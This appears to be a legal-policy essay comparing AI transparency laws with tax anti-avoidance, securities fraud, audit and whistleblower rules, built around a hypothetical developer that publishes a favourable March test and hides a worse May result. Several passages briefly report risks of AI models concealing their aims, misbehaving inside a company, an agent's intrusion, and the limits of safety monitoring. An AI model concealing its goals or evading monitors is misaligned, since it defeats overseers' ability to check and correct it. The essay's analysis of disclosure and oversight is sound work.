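Dodwell (2015), in *Spirit of the law*, thought the GAAR and modern methods of interpretation together made it almost impossible to gain an unintended tax advantage. HMRC's estimates of the tax lost to avoidance have fallen since the mid-2000s, but the decline began before the GAAR, and the government introduced several other measures in the same period, including a power to demand disputed tax before a case is settled. Duff, writing before the UK had a GAAR, described general anti-avoidance rules as "notoriously difficult to apply", particularly in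 countries with long and detailed tax codes.

The GAAR also works only in the government's favour. Dodwell gives the example of an investor who cashed in an insurance bond in the wrong way, and so faced a huge tax bill in one year and a loss he couldn't use in the next. HMRC insisted it had to collect whatever the law's wording required, and the investor got relief only by going to a tribunal. An anti-avoidance rule for AI disclosures would be fairer if it also let developers rely on the law's purpose, for example when they had given readers everything they needed but put it under the wrong heading.

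### Reporting schemes by their hallmarks

Since 2004 the UK has required promoters of tax schemes to report some schemes to HMRC when they start selling them. The duty depends on "hallmarks", which are features that abusive schemes often have, such as a demand that clients keep the scheme secret or a fee that depends on the tax saved. A scheme with a hallmark may be lawful. HMRC gives each reported scheme a number, which clients put on their tax returns. The details are narrow, but the power behind them is very broad. According to Picciotto, Parliament drafted the power so widely that its effect would depend on the regulations made under it.

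The reports mainly helped the government respond faster to avoidance schemes. The National Audit Office said in 2012 that HMRC had used them to help make 93 changes to tax law. It is less clear that they discouraged avoidance, because promoters had reported more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and HMRC still had about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes.

Legislators could adapt this idea to AI. The table lists some facts they could require a developer to report, with the events that suggest those facts.

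| Possible hallmark | Event that suggests it |
|---|---|
| The developer changes a limit, or explains what it means, when it releases a model that the change affects | OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex |
| The developer changes the test behind a numerical limit | xAI's modified versions of MASK |
| The developer relies on tests of an earlier version of the model | Google's Deep Think update |
| The developer makes firmer safety promises in a document that it does not treat as binding | Anthropic's two policies |

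Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so reporting one should not count as an admission. But each would take only a few lines to report, and a regulator could see that a report was missing without judging anyone's motives. Developers would look for ways around the list, as they might with any definition. A state would need to update the list more often than California updates its computing threshold.

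### What carries over to disclosure

The method in *Gregory* should work well against a developer that arranges its affairs to fall outside a transparency law. Regan takes an example from the legal scholar William Simon, in which a law limits subsidised irrigation to farms of fewer than 160 acres to help small family farms. A large agricultural company divides its land among several new companies, each with fewer than 160 acres, and claims the subsidy for all of them. A court with an anti-avoidance rule could treat the new companies as one farm and refuse the subsidy. Similarly, if a developer had an outside partner carry out the last stage of training simply to keep its own computing below 10²⁶ operations, the court could treat the model as a frontier model, and the developer would have to publish a transparency report.

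The method does not work on an empty disclosure. When the Supreme Court disregarded Averill, it still had a real event to tax, because Gregory had received valuable shares from her company. If a court disregarded the sentence "our safeguards are appropriate", it still could not work out how many questions the model answered or how long the virologists spent, and there would be no result to find if the company never ran the test.

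A court would therefore have to order the company to disclose again, or penalise it. An order would help only if it listed the missing facts, so the judge would have to write the rule the legislature had avoided writing. The order would also often come too late. The Compaq case ended about nine years after the trade. Unpaid tax is still worth collecting then, with interest, but a better description of a nine-year-old AI model would do very little to help anyone decide whether to use or regulate current models. SB 53's enforcement clause provides for civil penalties and does not mention such orders.

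Penalties are also harder to set for disclosure than for tax. The American penalty is a share of the tax the company failed to pay, so it grows with the size of the scheme. An empty disclosure leaves no unpaid amount on which to base a penalty. Legislators could instead use a share of revenue, as the EU does, but a large penalty for breaking a vague duty would encourage companies to disclose everything to be safe.

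Britain has already tried a disclosure law about tax avoidance. Dodwell was writing about a government proposal to make large businesses publish their tax strategies, including whether they tried to follow the spirit of the law. Parliament passed a version in 2016. Katarzyna Bilicka and colleagues later found that affected companies wrote more about tax but did not measurably reduce their tax avoidance.

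### Whether the purpose of AI disclosure laws is clear enough

To apply an anti-avoidance rule, a court must decide whether a company has defeated a law's purpose, so it must be able to identify that purpose. Dodwell notes that British judges have sometimes been unable to find one. When they apply the GAAR, they can look for it in almost anything that Parliament, the Treasury or HMRC published when the law was made. Regan adds that a law's purposes may conflict, or may be too abstract to guide behaviour.

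SB 53's purpose is clear enough to deal with an extreme case. The Legislature wanted readers to get accurate information. The first invented statement in the opening section gives no test results, so it is hard to call it a reasonable summary of results. Even without an anti-avoidance rule, a court might reject it by reading the statute in light of its purpose.

The purpose doesn't settle how much detail a company must give. The Legislature also wanted companies to write their own frameworks and protect their secrets, and a developer could cite either aim to defend a summary with only one or two scores.

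AB 2013 would be even harder to enforce in this way. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to describe each dataset, so OpenAI could argue that they chose to allow a general summary like its own. Under a double reasonableness test, OpenAI could also cite the law firm Goodwin's favourable reading of the filing as evidence that a reasonable lawyer could approve of it. British law also treats following an established practice that HMRC has accepted as a sign that an arrangement is not abusive. If California had a similar rule, each year in which the attorney general accepted vague filings would make them harder to challenge.

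Some gaps are deliberate, and anti-avoidance rules should not fill them. A court that extended SB 53's injury-based incident categories to OpenAI's July intrusion would be overruling the legislators who chose to narrow them. Lord Hoffmann, a British judge whom Dodwell quotes, argued similarly that Parliament can express an intention to impose a tax only through a statute, so successfully avoiding a tax that Parliament meant to impose "should be a contradiction in terms".

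The EU AI Act gives courts more guidance. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the summary of training content that providers must publish should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights, for example by listing the main data collections. A judge could ask whether an illustrator or a publisher could use a particular summary for that purpose, and a statement that some data "may be protected by copyright" would plainly fail that test.

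Legislators could write such a purpose into every disclosure duty. Picciotto recommends something similar for tax, with each type of provision stating the idea of fairness behind it, and thinks these statements should come before any general rule against avoidance. The Australian Treasury's *The coherent principles approach to tax* (2019) notes that drafters already use principles to decide what a tax law needs to do, but have tended to leave them out of the text. The wording of the purpose would matter a great deal, because one such as "to promote transparency" would give a judge almost nothing to apply. "To let an outside specialist judge how dangerous the model is" would at least make it clear that a summary without results had failed.

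## Liability for misleading statements and omissions

A court that rejects an empty disclosure usually cannot work out what the company should have written instead. American securities law avoids this problem by making companies compensate investors who lose money because of a misleading statement, which gives companies a reason to add the missing facts themselves. The law can apply even if every word of the statement is true.

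Suppose outside virologists test a model twice for the invented company in the opening section. In March the model gives usable answers to 11 of 40 questions, and the company's limit is 15. In May the virologists use better tools and get usable answers to 19. The company then publishes one sentence:

> In a three-week test in March, outside virologists found that our model was below our limit for biological risk.

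The sentence is true. Assume that the company's shares trade on a stock exchange and that investors read its safety reports.

### How a true statement can mislead

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits untrue statements of material fact. It also prohibits half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. The Supreme Court has given the example of a seller who mentions two new roads that may run near a property but not a third that may cut through it. The company's sentence about March is also a half-truth, because readers would assume that no later test had put the model above the limit.

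The omitted fact must be material under the *TSC Industries* test. For events that may never happen, the Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude, so even a small chance of a ruinous accident can be material.

In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let companies ignore evidence merely because it was not statistically significant. Doctors had told Matrixx about patients who lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, and the company argued that there were too few cases to matter. Under this ruling, an AI developer could not safely leave out a worrying result just because the test had only 40 questions.

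SEC Rule 12b-20 requires a public company filing a report to answer the questions on the form and add any other material information needed to keep those answers from misleading readers. If a form asked for the results of biological tests, the company could not report only its March results if leaving out the May results would mislead readers.

Companies can try to avoid liability by stating an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors assume that a company has some basis for its opinion, so it can mislead them by hiding how it reached that opinion. A company that says it believes its conduct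 is lawful may have to disclose that it never asked a lawyer, but it does not have to disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues had none.

OpenAI would probably have done fairly well under this test in its dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it gave its opinion that the model lacked long-range autonomy but also disclosed that it had no robust evaluation for that ability.

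### What investors cannot sue over

Pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5, even if another rule required the company to speak. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit that threatened demand for the oil, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit with investors. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by about 41%.

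Moab Partners, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose a trend it had omitted. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue over an omission under Rule 10b-5(b) unless it makes another statement misleading. By the Court's analogy, a child who eats a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting to "dessert", but not by keeping quiet. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules against a company that says nothing.

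Courts also dismiss legal claims based on puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. JPMorgan Chase described its risk management as "highly disciplined" while, according to its shareholders, it was helping Enron hide debt. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that this was puffery. A company's statement that it uses "rigorous methods that reflect industry best practice" is very similar.

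Safety claims can be more than puffery if a company supports them with facts. Massey Energy, a coal company, assured investors about safety and reported a low accident rate. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a judge let shareholders sue over these statements, and the case settled for $265 million.

Since 1995, a safe harbour has protected companies from investor suits over forecasts. Investors lose if the company identified the forecast as one and gave "meaningful" warnings about what could go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. In May 2001 American Express told investors that it expected lower losses on risky bonds, and two months later it announced an $826 million charge. An appeals court doubted that the company's vague warnings were meaningful, but still dismissed the case because the investors had not shown that the company knew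 its forecast was false.

A warning can itself mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the data of people using its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court let investors sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

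The table applies these tests to different ways of writing about the model that scored 11 in March and 19 in May. Investors would also have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or was reckless.

| What the company publishes | Likely result under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
| "In March our model was below our limit" | A half-truth, because it leaves out the May score |
| "We believe our model is below our limit" | Probably misleading, unless the company had a good reason to discount the May test |
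| "We hold ourselves to the highest standards of biological safety" | Probably puffery |
| "We expect our next model to be below our limit, but tests can underestimate a model" | Doubtful, because the company already knows that its March test underestimated the current model |
| Nothing about biology | No liability |

A cautious lawyer would therefore steer the company towards praise or silence.

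### SB 53's ban on misleading statements

The California Legislature prohibited frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so an executive's sincere belief in the results of a careless test would not be enough.

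Unlike Rule 10b-5, SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements has no separate clause about omissions. But the word "misleading" would add little to "false" if it did not cover half-truths, and the Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The sentence about the March test would probably violate the ban, although no court has ruled on what it covers. The act also does not say whose judgment decides what is material. It was not written to protect investors, and a danger to the public might not matter much to an investor.

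Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The table compares SB 53 with Rule 10b-5 and with Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public.

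| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant to the company's liability | Exempts reasonable, good-faith statements |
| Silence about a material fact that the law requires | Not enough | Enough | Enough, if a published document had to include the fact |
| Who can sue | Investors who traded, and the SEC | Investors who bought the shares | The attorney general |
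| Maximum cost to the company in such a suit | Investors' losses, plus any SEC penalty | Buyers' losses, up to the offering price | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is stricter than Rule 10b-5 about silence. A large developer's transparency report doesn't comply if it omits the developer's test results, even if nothing else in the report is misleading. The law's weakness is that the penalty is small and only one official can seek it.

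### Executives' signatures

Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or half-truth, and that they have evaluated the company's procedures for gathering the information in it. An executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the violation was wilful. SB 53 does not require anyone to sign a framework or transparency report.

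Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) studied the SEC's order in summer 2002 that executives of more than 900 large companies swear their accounts were accurate. They found no clear effect on share prices or trading. Most companies complied, so a signature did little to help investors tell honest firms from dishonest ones. The study does not show whether executives checked the accounts more carefully before signing, which may be the more important effect.

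An executive's signature on an AI safety report would probably help a prosecutor more than a reader, because an executive who had certified that they asked for every biological test result could not easily claim later that nobody had told them about one.

### The "AI washing" cases

The SEC has used securities law against companies that exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions settled the first such cases, for $225,000 and $175,000. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through system eliminated human order-taking, when people helped with the vast majority of orders. It imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, for allegedly raising more than $42 million by claiming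 that AI made purchases that contract workers were completing by hand.

All of these companies allegedly overstated what their AI could do. These cases do not show how the SEC would treat a developer that instead understates its AI's abilities by hiding a dangerous one.

### Anthropic's securities filing

Securities law and SB 53 now cover some of the same statements, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, though the registration statement had not yet taken effect. At $74, buyers would pay about $61 billion. If a misleading statement about model risk later caused the shares to lose 10% of that price, buyers who still held them could claim about $6.1 billion under Section 11,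 or 6,100 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The statutory safe harbour for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, but courts have developed a similar doctrine.

The risk factors in the October version of Anthropic's IPO filing run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they fill 93 of 335 pages and include the possibility that models will develop too quickly for adequate safety measures.

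*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October warning that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened, according to the Chinese translation in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). A company that had read the Alphabet decision would want to make this kind of correction.

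According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on internal estimates and expectations for future models, and had determined that no current model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason for adding the passage is not public. It may have had new evidence, or its lawyers may have become more cautious.

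The table compares the filing with the documents SB 53 requires. The account of models that conceal their aims and misbehave inside the company comes from *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

| Subject | What Anthropic tells investors | What its state-law documents cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up its own development | Anthropic has missed an acceleration before and may soon reach its threshold | Anthropic does not list automated research among the main risks in its compliance framework |
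| Models that conceal their aims | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | The framework describes how Anthropic assesses sabotage and loss of control |
| Misbehaviour by models inside Anthropic | It could undermine safety research and introduce flaws into future models | Anthropic sends summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use to the state in confidence |

Investors learned that Anthropic was close to a threshold in its voluntary policy, which California may not be able to enforce. SB 53's transparency reports have no obvious place for such a forecast because they cover models that a company is releasing.

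Anthropic sounded more confident in April, when it concluded in a report on its Mythos Preview model that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk" (quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation). This is consistent with the filing, since Anthropic was assessing one model in April and describing a general trend in October. It is unclear whether Anthropic wrote the April report to comply with any state law. But if investors could sue over that conclusion, the main issue under *Omnicare* would be Anthropic's basis for it.

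Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in its filing and mentions existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and wants a second prospectus for the public. Chakravorti's objection is about securities law, under which a danger to the public matters only if it could affect the investment.

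Long warnings are also weak evidence that a company is being candid. A company can be liable under Section 11 for understating a risk but rarely for overstating one, so careful and careless developers would both warn about catastrophe. IT之家 adds that sceptics could read a claim of imminent self-improvement as advertising. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration is more informative, because a company with nothing to correct would have little reason to write it.

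### Whether liability makes companies say less

We would expect companies to disclose less if they can lose billions over what they say but nothing over what they leave out. There is some evidence that they do. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies tended to provide less information after facing shareholder lawsuits over their disclosures.

But the threat of a lawsuit can also encourage disclosure, because a company that announces bad news early gives investors less to sue over. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) studied court decisions that unexpectedly changed the risk of lawsuits, and found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose. However, investors expect earnings news and would eventually see bad results anyway, whereas they may never find out about an AI model's bad result on a private biology test.

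The best reply to the objection is to pair liability for misleading statements with a duty to speak on named points. Suppose the invented company thinks discussing its May score carries a 1% chance of a $500 million judgment, an expected cost of $5 million. Leaving the score out would cost at most $1 million under SB 53, even if the attorney general were certain to notice, so the company does better by staying silent.

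Legislators could change this by raising the penalty for omitting a score to more than $5 million. They could also make it safer to disclose the score by specifying exactly what the company has to report. A statement such as "11 of 40 in March and 19 of 40 in May" is very hard to attack as misleading if it is true and the company also describes the test conditions. Most of the legal risk comes from the company's own description of what the scores mean. A law that names the exact facts to report is also easier to defend against a claim of compelled speech. Fining companies for omitting those facts would not give them a reason to weaken their own frameworks, since legislators would have decided what must be reported.

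A list of required disclosures will miss some important facts, so the law would still need a rule like Rule 12b-20 that makes companies add whatever keeps the listed facts from misleading readers. That would bring back some uncertainty, but less than a general duty to be transparent would, because companies would have to judge whether one particular number gives the wrong impression without another.

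Even this combination works only if someone outside the company can find out about the May test, because the attorney general cannot sue over a score that only the company knows about. Shareholders in a public company usually learn that something is wrong when bad news arrives and the share price falls. With a dangerous model, there may be no such signal before someone misuses it.

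## Audits, regulators' access and whistleblowers

The hypothetical company that published its March score of 11 and left out its May score of 19 faces little risk as long as nobody outside knows about the May test. The attorney general could learn about it from an auditor who had read the company's records, from a confidential filing or from an employee.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor could ask three different questions about the company, and the answers could differ.

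| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Did the company do what it said it would do? | Yes. Its framework promised a test by outside virologists, and the records show one |
| Is what it published true and not misleading? | No. The records also show a later test that put the model above the limit |
| Is what it does adequate? | Unclear. A limit of 15 may be too high, or three weeks of testing too short |

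If an audit checks only whether a company complied with its own framework, the company can pass by promising very little. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes one framework that says "we may also solicit external expert input", a promise the company keeps whether or not it consults anyone.

An auditor needs the company's records to check whether a statement is true. Judging whether a safeguard is adequate also requires a standard that the company did not write.

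Following accepted accounting principles does not always protect financial auditors from liability. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of three accountants over a footnote about loans that had ended up with their client's president. Eight expert witnesses had testified that the footnote followed accepted accounting principles. The court held that the testimony was persuasive but not conclusive, because the jury could still decide that the accounts as a whole were misleading.

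### The audit in Illinois's SB 315

Illinois is the only state that requires large AI developers to commission audits of this kind. California and New York dropped audit clauses from their bills, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The table summarises the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

| Subject | What SB 315 requires |
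|---|---|
| Auditor | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring specialists in frontier AI safety |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Scope | Compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
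| Findings | Whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations, and a detailed assessment of its internal controls |
| Publication | A high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days of receiving it |

NYU Stern describes the audit as a check on whether a developer has followed its own framework. The text seems to go further, because the section the auditor checks compliance with also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A conscientious auditor would therefore have to consider whether the sentence about March was misleading. But the section does not say how safe a model must be, so the auditor could not fail a company for setting its limit too high. NYU Stern defends leaving this out because experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, but it wants other states to set standards for what a framework must contain.

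The act deals with incident reports in a separate section, so the audit does not cover them. An auditor would not have to check whether a company was wrong to decide that it need not report an event like OpenAI's July intrusion.

Developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see many reports before 2029. A developer could avoid the Illinois audit by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law also required independent audits, as MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

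### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. The next month, Enron complained about an Andersen accountant who had objected to its methods, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

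Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act gave independent directors, instead of managers, the job of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

The inspections seem to have helped. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) was able to compare inspectable and uninspectable auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after inspections began,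 which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

But the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. It tends to pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Auditors can also game inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised the paperwork for some of them beforehand.

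The most direct evidence on who should pay auditors comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. Half kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

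The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much payment alone mattered, and a smokestack is easier to measure than an AI model. Still, Illinois has adopted none of these changes, though it could fairly easily. SB 315 already makes large developers share the state's costs of running the law, and a similar charge could pay for auditors that the state assigns.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

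METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can learn from documents the public does not see. The reviews are voluntary and not audits under any state law.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. The public version has redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR using the company's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had no other access, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

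The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their assessment is much less reassuring than the headline conclusion, since the models' abilities are improving quickly.

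Anthropic left some examples out of the published report, and these led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read the whole published report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

A second case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

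METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was not false, since it matched the company's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold of two. An audit confined to compliance would have had no reason to object.

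METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR's critical reviews suggest that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about access is harder to answer, because a company that dislikes its reviewer can choose a more lenient one, as sellers of mortgage securities did with credit ratings.

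Anthropic has since given METR better terms. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic can still redact what they write.

### How to check a redaction

Readers of a redacted document cannot tell whether the removed text is a trade secret or an embarrassing result. SB 315 permits redactions only when "necessary" for one of its listed purposes, and it requires the developer to keep the removed text for five years.

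METR's agreements with companies add a check by someone who has read the unredacted text. METR may say whether a company redacted its review and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that, except where noted, nothing it had removed was important to its conclusions.

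METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

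Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this relies too much on trust, given how young the science is. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might seize control, so auditors have few standards to apply, and researchers can't develop those standards from evidence they can't see. Anthropic said that its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, especially for people who want AI development to slow down, but it does not seem to justify everything Anthropic left out in August, because METR was later able to publish the figure of 1.97.

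Courts have a stricter procedure for government secrets. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a US agency that withholds requested documents generally has to list each one with a reason, and a judge can read the originals in private. SB 315 gives Illinois officials no clear right to read the unredacted audit report. It entitles them to the report "with redactions", although it also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests. Unless the attorney general sues and demands the documents, the only outsider with a clear right to read the redacted text is the auditor, whom the developer pays.

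### Reporting to a regulator in confidence

Companies can tell a regulator things they would not want rivals or opposing lawyers to read. A confidential filing can therefore be much more specific than a public one, at least if the regulator knows what to ask for.

Since the 2010 tax year, the US tax authority, the IRS, has required large companies to file a form, Schedule UTP, listing the tax positions they think they might lose. A position generally goes on the list if the company has set aside money for it in its audited accounts. A company that tells its investors it may owe another $50 million therefore has to tell the IRS which deduction is in doubt. This trigger is clever because the company has already made the judgment for its investors and an auditor has checked it.

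Erin Towery (2017) compared confidential tax returns with public accounts and found that, after the schedule took effect, companies set aside less money for uncertain tax positions but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Some had apparently changed their accounts to avoid listing a position on the schedule. The IRS may still have learned a lot from the positions that companies did list, but the rule made the accounts less informative for investors.

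SB 53 and SB 315 require large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes. These filings matter because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agent did in July.

The trigger has the same weakness as Schedule UTP. A company can avoid reporting an alarming assessment by writing fewer assessments, or blander ones. Its framework has to describe some process for assessing these risks, but the company writes the framework. Because the summary is confidential, no journalist or rival will notice if it is empty. Illinois limits access to officials with a specific need to know. If none of them has the expertise to ask a follow-up question, confidential reporting can be a worse check than a short public report.

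### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal the May test even if the company has kept it out of every filing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Among the employees who revealed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result.

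Congress has since expanded awards for tax and securities cases.

| | Tax (IRS) | Securities (SEC) |
|---|---|---|
| Award | 15% to 30% of the money collected | 10% to 30% of the money collected |
| Usual minimum case | More than $2 million in dispute | More than $1 million in penalties |
| Results | More than $1.2 billion in awards since 2007, on about $7 billion collected | More than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024 |

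The best-known tax whistleblower award went to Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who told the US government how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans hide money. UBS paid $780 million in 2009, and Birkenfeld received $104 million after serving a prison sentence for his part in the scheme. Awards also attract weak tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people.

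SB 53 offers whistleblowers no award and protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The Governor of California (2025) described the protection more broadly, as covering whistleblowers who disclose "significant health and safety risks". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An earlier version had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

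California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations to the state, so "illusion" is too strong. Suppose a programmer with no safety duties finds the May score in a shared folder. If the company has published its misleading sentence about March, the programmer can report a suspected violation. If the company has published nothing misleading and promised very little in its framework, there may be a danger but no violation, and the general law may not protect the programmer. A framework with few promises therefore reduces both what an employee can safely report and what an auditor can find the company has failed to do.

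SB 315 uses the same definition of a covered employee. Like California, Illinois requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who made the report monthly updates.

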